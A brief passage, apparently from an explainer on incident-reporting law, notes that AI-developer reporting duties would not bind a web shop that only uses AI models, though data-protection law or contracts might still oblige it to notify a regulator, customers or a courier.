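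None of these reporting duties would apply to the web shop, because it uses AI models but doesn't develop them. If the spare key had exposed customers' personal data, data-protection law might still require the shop to notify a regulator or the customers. Its contracts may also require it to warn business partners such as the courier.
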